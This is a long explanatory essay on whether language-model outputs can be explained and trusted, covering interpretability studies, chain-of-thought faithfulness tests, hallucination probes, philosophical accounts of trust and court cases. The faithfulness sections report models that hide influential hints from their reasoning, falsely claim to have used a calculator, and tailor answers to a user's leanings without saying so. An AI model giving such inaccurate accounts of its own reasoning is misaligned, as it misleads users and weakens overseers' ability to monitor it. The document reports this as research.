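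Researchers can sometimes find out how a model produced an answer by studying its internal computation, a field called interpretability. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The researchers trained a second network to imitate much of the model's internal computation using 30 million "features", units that often correspond to a recognisable idea such as Texas, and mapped how these features affected one another. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had therefore inferred the answer by first identifying the state, although it also used a memorised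 shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, makes the best-known argument about which explanations deserve trust. Developers often train an opaque model and then build a simpler one to explain it. Rudin objects that the simpler model must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the opaque model in every case, nobody would need the opaque model. A simpler model that matches in 90% of cases misdescribes the other 10%, and the person relying on it can't tell which cases those are. Even where the outputs match, the two models may have computed them from different facts.

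Rudin's alternative is to use a model that people can read directly. One of her examples predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. In tests on data from a Florida county, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that some US courts use. Rudin concludes that developers often give up interpretability for no gain in accuracy, at least when the data come in tables with meaningful columns.

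This view is hard to apply to large language models. Their input is text rather than a few meaningful columns of data, their behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, and they use the same numbers for subjects as different as contract law and cooking. Nobody has written a list of rules that can summarise a court judgment as well as a language model can.

A developer can still follow Rudin's advice for part of a system. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a language model translates a question into a short computer program, and ordinary software then runs the program to get the answer. The program is a faithful explanation because running it produced the answer. But the translation into code remains opaque, and the method doesn't work for open-ended questions that nobody can express as a program. For most questions people ask chatbots, the only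 explanations available are the kind Rudin distrusted.

### When a model describes its own working

The easiest way to get an explanation is to ask the model for one. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

Lindsey and colleagues found a different method inside the model, with two paths running at once. One path estimated the sum at about 92. The other handled only the last digits, and worked like a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model combined the two results to get 95. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition in different ways. Its explanation imitates those in its training text,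 which people wrote about their own arithmetic.

The school method is an excellent justification because anyone can use it to confirm that the answer is 95, but it is a false description of how the model got that answer. This difference matters more when the reader can't easily redo the working.

Lindsey and colleagues show this with two calculations. When the model had to calculate the square root of 0.64, they traced its answer to a real computation of the root of 64. For the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out directly, the model wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator, and they found no sign of any calculation, though their method could have missed one. In another version of the cosine problem, the prompt included a final answer of 4 that the user claimed to have worked out by hand. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model worked backwards from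 4 and gave a cosine of 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's working for the cosine changed to fit, but its square root was correct whatever the user suggested.

### Testing written reasoning with hints

Many models now write out a "chain of thought", a passage of step-by-step reasoning, before they answer. This improves their results on hard problems and seems to show how they reached them. Researchers can test whether it does, without looking inside the model, by planting a cause and checking whether the reasoning mentions it:

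1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different option.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option, since the hint probably caused the change.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. As Young recounts, they either arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the right answers followed a pattern, or attributed an answer to an authority. The models followed these cues but didn't mention them in their explanations. In 2025 Anthropic tested two models trained to reason at length, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than the reasoning that mentioned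 it, so detail is not evidence that an explanation is accurate.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), with 498 questions from two collections and 41,832 runs. The five hints that he put into words changed 10,276 answers. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, according to another AI model that judged their reasoning. The rate varied by hint. It also varied by model, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, but larger models did no better than smaller ones.

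| What the hint said | Answers it changed | Reasoning that acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Hidden data attached to the question give this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

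The models' explanations were most likely to mention hints that involved breaking rules and least likely to mention hints that applied social pressure. This is a problem for ordinary users, whose prompts are much more likely to include an expert's opinion than a stolen answer key.

These percentages depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge was more lenient, and that the model may have changed in between. Grading the same 10,276 cases a second way raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. The results establish that reasoning often leaves out a decisive influence, but they don't give a dependable rate for any one model.

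A person who reads only the final answers would miss most acknowledgments of the hint. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning passages referred to the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning and in none of its answers.

Newer models have the same problem. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, and all of them followed simple hints, often without saying so. GPT-5.5 followed simple hints without mentioning them at a rate 38 percentage points above chance, but only 5 points above chance when it had to decode the hints by calculation. A model has to write out a calculation it can't do internally, so its written reasoning is better evidence about a long derivation than about a sum like 36 + 59, which it can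 finish before it writes a word.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, used cues closer to everyday life. In one scenario, a user asks about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and evidence of the user's political leanings appears either in the user's message or in the output of a tool, such as an email search. Among answers that matched the user's leanings, the researchers counted how often the model's reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 open-weight models stated this less often when the evidence came through a tool, by between 8 and 77 percentage points. They also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material such as browsing history. An assistant connected to its user's files may therefore tell the user what they want to hear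 without saying so in its reasoning.

### Whether leaving something out makes an account false

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that these tests confuse an incomplete account with an unfaithful one. A model's computation is spread over a vast number of small operations, and any account in sentences has to leave most of them out. They applied other tests to reasoning that had failed the hint test. One replaced the whole passage with three dots to see whether the answer changed, and another made the model unlearn a single step. For some models, more than half of the passages passed one of these other tests, so the model was using what it had written. They also found that a hint can affect the answer partly through reasoning that never mentions it.

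They then sampled the reasoning many times. With the professor hint, Gemma 3 4B mentioned the professor in at least one of 16 attempts in close to 90% of cases. This suggests that when a single attempt left the professor out, the omission was due to chance. But when the hint was in hidden data or a pattern of markings, further attempts made almost no difference to how often the model mentioned it.

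Their argument shows that a missing hint doesn't make the rest of the reasoning false, but it is less help to someone deciding whether to believe an answer. If the model chose an option because of a passing remark about a professor, the reader most needed to know about that remark, and an account that omits it is misleading even if every sentence in it is accurate. Readers also normally see only one passage of reasoning rather than 16.

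### Features that mark a name as familiar

Interpretability researchers can examine a model's internals instead of relying on its own explanations, and they have learned a fair amount about one kind of hallucination. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for where a model encodes whether it recognizes an entity. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they dropped the rest.

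The researchers used sparse autoencoders to read the model's internal state. These networks represent the state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Some features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. The same features worked for all four kinds of item. One responded to LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*, and another to the made-up player Wilson Brown and the non-existent film *20 Angry Men*. These features were clearest in the model's middle layers.

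A feature that goes along with unfamiliar names might still have no effect on what the model does. To find out, Ferrando and colleagues changed the internal state directly:

x_new = x + αd

Here x is the model's internal state at a given token, d is the direction that represents the feature, and α sets how far x is moved along d. Researchers asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown items. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature, the model refused to answer nearly all of them, and it even refused to answer a question about a famous basketball player. Removing the "unknown" direction from the model's weights sharply reduced refusals. Strengthening the "known" feature affected refusals less, but it could make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown. These effects were all weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

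They also found part of the mechanism. Later parts of the model recall a fact by attending to the name and copying information from it. The "unknown" feature reduces that attention, so those parts retrieve less information.

### A refusal that familiar names switch off

Lindsey and colleagues found a fuller version of this mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they gave the model the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual chat formatting, it completed the sentence with "Pickleball", although Batkin is not a known athlete. In a chat, it replied that it had no record of him.

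The difference comes from a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default in any chat and make the model refuse. An unfamiliar name strengthens them, while a familiar one, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features and let the model reply.

Interventions mostly confirmed this. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for the question about Batkin, the model named a sport, apparently at random, and once chose chess. When they suppressed the same features for the question about Jordan, it sometimes gave a vague reply instead of "basketball". But activating the "unknown name" features did not stop it from answering about Jordan, and most effects required interventions much stronger than the features' natural activity. The experiments also used single prompts, so they don't show how often the mechanism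 determines the outcome.

The mechanism can fail. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Recognising Karpathy's name had been enough to weaken the refusal, even though the model had not learned which papers he wrote. The model declined without any intervention when asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

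This explanation fits the view because it predicts where errors will occur. A model that works this way should be most likely to invent things about people and subjects it has partly learned. It should be less likely to invent things about people it has never encountered, because it still declines to answer when it doesn't recognize a name. The invented sixth case in the lawyer's summary may have the same cause, since contract law is a very familiar subject, but nobody has traced an error of that kind.

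### The commit-abstain circuit

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked why models answer when their internal states already contain signs that they shouldn't. They studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. Half the task was to answer ordinary questions, and the other half was to decline questions that had no definite answer or whose supporting passage lacked the necessary information.

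They measured each model's leaning just before it wrote its first word:

Δ = (highest score of any token that begins an answer) − (highest score of any token that begins a refusal)

A Δ of zero or more indicates that the model is about to answer, and the sign of Δ matched what the model then did 97.6% of the time. Δ was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the models did detect the difference. But Δ was often still above zero for unanswerable questions, and the models answered them.

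Because a model adds together the outputs of its parts, Nguyen and colleagues could split Δ into a contribution from each part. They attached an adjustable gate to every part and used training to identify the parts that mattered, which were about 5% of the total in the typical model. They call these parts the commit-abstain circuit. The parts that push towards answering tend to act in earlier layers than those that push towards declining. By the time the later parts act, the push towards answering has often built up too far for them to reverse.

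Amplifying the parts changed the models' decisions in the expected directions. The table gives averages over the ten models for amplification of up to three times.

| Change to the model | Answers an unanswerable question | Declines an answerable one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Amplify the parts that favour answering | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Amplify the parts that favour declining | 19.7% | 41.5% |

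Extreme amplification of the parts of the models that favour answering eliminated nearly all mistaken refusals. But even with the parts that favour declining at a thousand times their normal strength, the models still answered many questions they should have declined.

One result fits less well, because removing the parts that favour answering should make a model decline more often but mainly had the opposite effect. Nguyen and colleagues explain that these parts also carry much of the information that separates answerable questions from unanswerable ones. This explanation is plausible, but it means "favours answering" is only a rough label for what the parts do.

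Nguyen and colleagues did not study the most familiar hallucinations, which are false answers to answerable questions, so the circuit does not explain those either. For example, a model may give the wrong title for Adam Kalai's dissertation or the wrong meaning for PGGB.

### Probes that detect invented content

A simpler use of a model's internal state is to train a detector on it. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built detectors, called probes, that score each token as the model writes it. They collected long answers that were full of names, dates and citations. Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, labelled each of these as supported or not. A probe then learned to predict the labels from the model's internal state:

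p = σ(w · h + b)

In this formula, h is the list of numbers representing the internal state at a token, w and b are the probe's learned weights, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The calculation adds almost no compute to generating the answer.

On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the simple probe had an AUROC of 0.87. A version that also made small changes to the model reached 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy, which requires generating many extra answers. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of genuine items, the better probe caught 72% of the invented ones. If a long report contained 200 names, dates and citations, 20 of them invented, the probe would flag about 14 invented items and 18 genuine ones, and miss six invented items. This would save a lot of checking, but a lawyer could not rely on the probe alone before filing the document.

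Obeso and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. When they used a probe to stop the model in the middle of doubtful answers, reducing errors meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers. The labels are also imperfect, since a human checker agreed with only 84% of a small sample. A probe trained on invented items can also miss a false connection between real ones, such as a real case cited for something the court never held.

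Later detectors do somewhat better. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the simple formula with a small neural network and reports a significant improvement. Nguyen and colleagues trained a detector on the parts of their circuit. The detector raised the accuracy of the decision to answer or decline from 69% to 81% and cut mistaken refusals from 32.0% to 12.7%.

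The comparisons also show how much knowing about the circuit helped. The circuit detector had an average AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.76 for a detector using the same number of parts chosen at random from outside the circuit, so the circuit's parts were more useful for detection. But HaMI, an existing detector that reads the model's full internal state and involves no theory of how the model decides, reached 0.84, so most of the benefit was available without knowing about the circuit.

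A probe can flag an error without explaining it. A high score on a case name means that the model's internal state resembles the states that accompanied invented items in the probe's training. It doesn't show whether the model substituted one case for another or filled a gap with something plausible. Obeso and colleagues found that a probe trained on one model could detect invented items in another model's text, usually with an AUROC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. The first model receives the second model's text as input, so the probe has no access to how the second model produced it.

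The reason to trust a probe is its record in tests rather than an understanding of the process, and this is a reliabilist reason. As with any such record, the results can change with the task. By running more tests, Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained only on short answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers. They also found that probes trained on names and dates worked well on mathematics.

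### How much the explanations leave out

The accounts of circuits are closer to real explanations, but they are incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. They chose their published examples from these successes and say that even those examples capture only a small fraction of what the model is doing. The method doesn't explain why the model attends to one part of a prompt rather than another, so it can't show why the model used the suggested answer to the cosine problem.

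Rudin's objection applies here too, because the network with 30 million features is a second model that imitates the first and doesn't match it everywhere. The researchers address this by testing each account with an intervention in the original model, as they did when they swapped Texas for California. This is a much better check than the methods Rudin criticized usually offered, but it confirms only the parts of the process that the researchers found.

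The examples are also simple, and most concern a single word, such as a city or a sport. A legal summary runs to hundreds of words, and each word would need its own diagram of features and connections. Few lawyers could read these diagrams, and those who could would find it quicker to look up the case.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) pose the most direct challenge to this view in *Would this change your answer?*, which tested whether explanations help to predict behaviour. They gave an AI agent a transcript of a model behaving oddly and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked whether the change would stop the behaviour. Some agents could also use one of three interpretability tools, including sparse autoencoders. None of the tools improved the predictions for either of the main models studied, whichever of three agents used them. The tools often detected both the relevant part of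 the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. One tool's output gave the cause explicitly in only 0.6% of the cases where there was one to find.

The result is serious because prediction under new conditions was supposed to be this view's main advantage. But it has limits, since the agents could read the models' internal states but not alter them, and the study didn't include the circuit diagrams that Lindsey and colleagues used. The same kinds of tools have also helped in "auditing games", in which investigators try to discover a habit that researchers have secretly trained into a model.

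Karvonen and colleagues got better explanations from simple experiments on the prompt. Gemma 3 27B misread a short program and gave the wrong range for its random numbers in 26 of 30 attempts. The names "max" and "min" in the program caused the mistake. When the researchers changed them to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts. In another case, a model invented a file name because its instructions were to reply with "no other text". Without that instruction, it pointed out that the file was missing. These explanations identify what caused the error and how to prevent it, although they don't describe anything inside the model. Each investigation cost only a dollar or two.

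### Leaving the explanations to experts

Defenders of the view reply that users don't need to read the explanations themselves. Patients benefit from a pathologist's analysis of a tissue sample that they couldn't interpret. A developer who knows that a famous name can stop a model from refusing could train it on obscure questions about famous people, then check whether the "known answer" features still respond to the name alone. An auditor could look inside the model for reasoning that works backwards from the user's suggestion, which no reader would detect in the text. Lindsey and colleagues suggest this kind of audit, but note that they knew what they were looking for in their own examples.

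This is the best use of the research so far, and it doesn't require a complete account of the model, because an explanation of one common failure is enough to design a test or a repair for it. But auditors need access to the model's internal state. Ferrando, Obeso and Nguyen, each with colleagues, studied models that anyone can download, while Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, its own model. Outsiders can't repeat such work on most commercial chatbots unless the developer gives them access. A user who relies on an expert's explanation is therefore trusting both the expert and the company that decided what the expert could see.

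## The view that trust belongs to accountable people and institutions

Some philosophers hold that trust in the expert and the company is the only real trust involved. On this view, a language model can be reliable or unreliable, as a ladder can, but only people and organisations can deserve trust, because only they can be held accountable for what they do.

Much everyday trust works this way. Few patients could judge a pharmacist's explanation of how a drug works, but they know that the pharmacist can lose their licence. People who state something as fact also take some responsibility for it, since listeners can demand an explanation if it proves false and may stop believing them. A chatbot has no licence or livelihood to lose if what it says is false.

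A company's willingness to be held accountable can also be evidence that its system is accurate. Suppose a law firm asks two companies to pay it $1,000 for every legal summary that contains an invented case. If one company's system invents a case in one of every ten thousand summaries and the other's in one of every three, the promise costs the first company an average of 10 cents a summary and the second $333. Only the first can afford to make the promise at a low price, so even a client who can't test the system can take the offer as evidence of a low error rate. This works only if the client notices the invented cases and the company is able to pay.

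### Betrayal and disappointment

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance by arguing that only trust can be betrayed. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had overslept, they might have been disappointed but not betrayed, because they were relying on his habits and not on his goodwill towards them. For Baier, trusting people means leaving them able to do harm while expecting their goodwill to stop them.

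Baier also describes trust as entrusting, in which one person puts something valuable in another's care and leaves some decisions to them. A babysitter who repaints the nursery purple, even out of kindness, breaks that trust by doing more than the parents entrusted to them. Someone who asks a chatbot to tidy a paragraph and gets it back with an invented statistic has a similar complaint, but on this account the complaint is against the company that provides the chatbot.

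*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) applies the distinction to AI by comparing three accounts of trust. The table shows what each account requires and whether Ryan thinks AI qualifies.

| Condition for trust | Rational account | Affective account | Normative account | Does AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that it will do the task | Required | Required | Required | Yes |
| Belief that it is competent | Required | Required | Required | Yes |
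| Vulnerability to what it does | Required | Required | Required | Yes |
| Possibility of betrayal | Not required | Required | Required | No |
| The right motive | Not required | Goodwill | Commitment to the relationship | No |

AI meets every condition of the rational account, but Ryan argues that this account describes reliance rather than trust, because it predicts behaviour and ignores motives. Ryan borrows an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats the women on his staff properly only because he fears legal sanctions, so they can rely on him even though he isn't trustworthy.

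On this view, a chatbot that often hallucinates is unreliable, and fixing the hallucinations would make it reliable but not trustworthy. Whether to trust is a question about the company, such as whether it tested the chatbot and was honest about the results.

Bryson (2018), in *AI & Global Governance*, reaches the same conclusion from the idea that trust holds only between peers. Nobody should need to trust an AI system, Bryson argues, since engineers can establish how likely it is to do its task and the law can hold its makers to account. Bryson thinks this is possible even for complex AI, because societies have long held banks and governments to account, although human brains are harder to inspect than software. Developers should record who wrote which code and why, test the system before release and monitor it afterwards, and they should be liable for damage unless they can prove they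 did this. The law should never treat the AI itself as responsible. An AI with legal personhood would be "the ultimate shell company", because legal penalties work only on those who suffer from losing money, status or liberty.

Bryson's example of good record-keeping is the driverless car, whose makers could show within a week of a fatal crash what the car had detected and why it acted as it did. Chatbot logs can show which version of a model wrote a false sentence and what documents it had, but seldom why it wrote the sentence. They can still show whether the company had tested for errors of that kind, which a court often needs to know.

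People say they trust AI, and they also trust animals and institutions, so critics of this view ask why machines should be an exception. In *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, Al responds by examining what purpose the concepts of trust and trustworthiness serve, and concludes that neither fits relations between people and AI. The Belfer Center's *AI and Trust* gives a practical reason to distinguish interpersonal trust from the social trust that lets strangers share a room. It predicts that people will mistake AI services for friends, which will benefit the corporations that control those services.

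Ryan's example of the employer is a problem for this view because it also applies to companies. An AI company that reduces hallucination only because it fears lawsuits is reliable but not trustworthy. Liability therefore can't produce trust in Baier's sense. The normative account suits companies better, since it requires a commitment and someone to blame when the commitment fails. Baier also allows mixed cases, in which customers rely on a shopkeeper's interest in profit and trust him not to wish them harm. For someone asking a chatbot about a drug dose, either self-interest or goodwill is enough if it leads the company to get the answer right.

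### The charge that chatbots are indifferent to truth

Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) make a harsher argument, that chatbot output is "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. A bullshitter, such as a student bluffing through an essay on a book he hasn't read, doesn't care whether what he says is true, whereas a liar keeps track of the truth in order to hide it. Routledge (2025) sets out to rebut their argument in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*

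Hicks and colleagues start from the fact that developers design language models to produce convincing text. If a model has no intentions, it can't intend to tell the truth, and its output is what they call soft bullshit, produced without any attempt to deceive. If it has something like intentions, these come from its function, which is to sound like a person, and its output is hard bullshit, which misleads the audience about what the speaker is doing. They are confident of the first charge and more tentative about the second.

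By this argument, a chatbot's correct answers are bullshit too, because they come from the same process as its false ones. This is also a reason against using the word "hallucination", which implies that something unusual happens when an answer is false and lets developers blame the model for their product's errors.

Lack of concern for truth can't be enough for bullshit, since a rock lacks that concern too. The charge also depends on chatbots producing sentences that people take for sincere statements. Even then, it matters to a user whether anything in the process makes a true answer more likely than a false one. Several things can: developers can reward correct answers in training, a search tool can supply documents, and in Claude 3.5 Haiku an unfamiliar name strengthens the features that lead to a refusal. None of this amounts to caring about the truth, but a chatbot's answers can still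 depend on the facts, as a thermometer's readings depend on the temperature. The argument shows that a chatbot isn't a sincere speaker, but only testing can settle how closely its answers follow the facts.

Routledge objects that the argument has implausible implications and that its wider aims are incoherent. The paper also presents evidence that calling the output bullshit does practical harm in education, where the label conflicts with current views of good teaching and undermines efforts to reduce the harm these tools do. Routledge does not rule out better-targeted criticism.

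### Accounts on which a machine can be trustworthy

In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Simion and Kelp (2023) reject the goodwill condition as too human-centred. They define trustworthiness as a strong disposition to meet one's obligations, and derive an artefact's obligations from its functions. A design function is what the designer intended the artefact to do. An etiological function is an effect of earlier examples that benefited people and helps explain why such artefacts still exist. Knives, for example, have the etiological function of cutting.

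An AI's design can conflict with its etiological function, which is the effect that explains why systems of its kind exist. Simion and Kelp imagine a cancer-detecting AI designed to crash whenever it encounters an ordinary tumour. It works as designed, but such systems exist because they recognise tumours, so Simion and Kelp count it as untrustworthy. In their account, the etiological function overrides the design.

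On this view, whether hallucination counts as a failure depends on why people keep using chatbots. If it is because chatbots answer questions correctly, one that often hallucinates fails its obligations, even if its designers aimed only at fluent text. If it is for company or help with style, a chatbot could fulfil its function while inventing facts.

Critics raised the same difficulty about YouTube's recommendation system, which might be excellent at keeping people watching while it spreads conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, accept that such a system would be trustworthy at keeping people watching, just as a gang member who promptly carries out a killing is a trustworthy gang member. This is consistent, but it means that a user learns little from the word "trustworthy" until someone specifies the task.

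Kelp and Simion also question the claim that machines can't betray people. They use the philosopher Katherine Hawley's example of a man who brings extra sandwiches to work every day. His colleagues may predict that he will bring them tomorrow, but they have no right to expect it of him. If betrayal means failing to do what others may rightly expect, an AI can betray its users, because its function determines what it ought to do. A defender of Ryan can answer that a lift ought to work too, but people don't blame it when it fails. Kelp and Simion also worry that patients who don't trust AI may refuse to rely on it, even though it now diagnoses some cancers much better than doctors do.

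Song's *Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023) proposes, as a compromise, that trustworthy AI requires both reliable technology and trustworthy people around it. A chatbot that often hallucinates would therefore not be trustworthy even if the company behind it were honest, nor would an accurate chatbot from a dishonest company. Kelp and Simion object that a network of people and technology can treat some groups unjustly even if everyone in it means well and every part works.

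Jacovi and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, base trust on a contract, meaning any explicit or implicit understanding of how the AI will behave. A person trusts the AI when they believe it will keep the contract and accept the risk that it won't. The trust is warranted only if the AI's actual ability to keep the contract causes it. A chatbot that invents one citation in ten could keep a contract to write readable drafts but break one to cite only real cases. A weakness of this account is that users and companies may have different contracts in mind. A user may assume that the citations are real, while the company promises much less in small print below the text box.

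The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* that to trust something is to stop asking whether it will do its job. Climbers trust their ropes in this sense, and people trust an online calendar when they follow it without checking. An essay in the New Statesman (2021) describes such trust as a way of making outside processes part of oneself, which saves much effort but leaves the mind unprotected. It suggests this is why people can feel betrayed by an object, much as they do when their own memory fails.

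On this account, hallucinations do damage because users who have stopped checking don't catch invented facts. The account doesn't recommend that users stop checking. A climber who tested the rope before every move would never get up the cliff, but a rope that failed one time in ten would need that testing. The Prindle Institute, introducing an interview with C. Thi Nguyen, warns that unquestioning trust in devices puts people at the mercy of large corporations, which leads back to the question of who controls the devices.

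More recently, Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, uses Wittgenstein's *On Certainty* to argue that the most basic trust comes before any justified belief and extends to objects, surroundings and people's own senses. If so, philosophers who reserve trust for people have started from a special case. But the argument may not apply to chatbots, because children have to trust something before they can learn to doubt, whereas adults usually have other sources to compare a chatbot with when they first use one.

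### An airline's responsibility for its chatbot

Courts can leave much of this dispute aside, because they have to decide who pays. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled, but it linked to a page that gave the opposite rule. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied in time, but Air Canada refused the refund.

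In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, treated this as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to establish five things:

1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care. It did, because it was selling a service to a consumer.
2. The statement was untrue or misleading. The linked page showed that it was.
3. Air Canada made the statement negligently. The tribunal found that it had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot's accuracy.
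4. Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement.
5. The reliance caused a loss, which was the difference between the two fares.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal understood this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which is close to the shell company that Bryson had warned about. The tribunal rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Air Canada also pointed out that Moffatt could have followed the link. The tribunal replied that the airline had not explained why customers should check one part of its website against another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

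The decision doesn't bind other courts. Moffatt used the chatbot before ChatGPT was released, and Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, so it may not have been a language model. The tribunal's reasoning would still apply to a language model. It applies less easily to the developer of a general chatbot, because Air Canada was describing its own fares to its own customer. If Moffatt had asked ChatGPT the same question, the airline would not have made the statement, and OpenAI would not have been selling the ticket.

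### Lawyers who file invented cases

Courts penalise lawyers who file hallucinated citations. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm for submitting non-existent decisions generated by ChatGPT. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and got the answer yes. The judge saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must ensure the accuracy of what they file. He also found that these lawyers had stood by the cases after others questioned the cases.

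An English court dealt with two such matters together in June 2025. In one, 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist, and the solicitor had relied on his client's legal research. The court warned that lawyers who put false material before it risk contempt proceedings and, in the worst cases, referral to the police.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions involving hallucinated material. It listed about 120 cases in May 2025 and more than 500 by November. Many of the cases involve people who represent themselves and so have no law licence to lose. The database leaves out false citations that nobody noticed, and some of the growth may come from judges and opponents checking more carefully. Still, the early fines didn't end the practice. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama concluded that fines and embarrassment were not deterring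 lawyers enough, and removed three lawyers from the case.

A judge who receives a brief can place some trust in the lawyer's signature, because the lawyer is accountable for any false citation and can't pass that responsibility to the chatbot. The threat of a fine gives the lawyer a strong reason to look up all six citations in a brief, though it doesn't help the lawyer tell which one is false.

### False statements about real people

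The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires personal data to be accurate and gives people a right to have errors corrected. In April 2024 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, complained to Austria's data protection authority that ChatGPT kept giving the wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could block it only by also blocking other information about the person. This fits how language models work, since they don't store birthdays in a table where a developer could change one entry.

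The group's second complaint, filed in Norway in March 2025, concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen. ChatGPT had falsely said that he murdered two of his sons and went to prison for 21 years, in a story that included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. By the time noyb complained, OpenAI had added web search to ChatGPT, and this update had stopped it from repeating the story before any regulator ruled. The group objected that the false information might still be inside the model.

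Defamation law has been less help to the people concerned. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the American radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on several grounds. The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong and soon found that the claim was false, so he could not reasonably have taken it as fact. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, since it had worked to reduce errors and warned users about them. He also admitted that he had suffered no loss.

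A plaintiff would have a stronger case if a reader believed the claim and acted on it. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025, alleging that it lost customers after an AI Overview included the false claim that the state's attorney general was suing it. Other disputes end without a ruling, as when Meta settled with the activist Robby Starbuck in August 2025 after its chatbot falsely linked him to the 2021 attack on the US Capitol.

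### What the new EU liability rules cover

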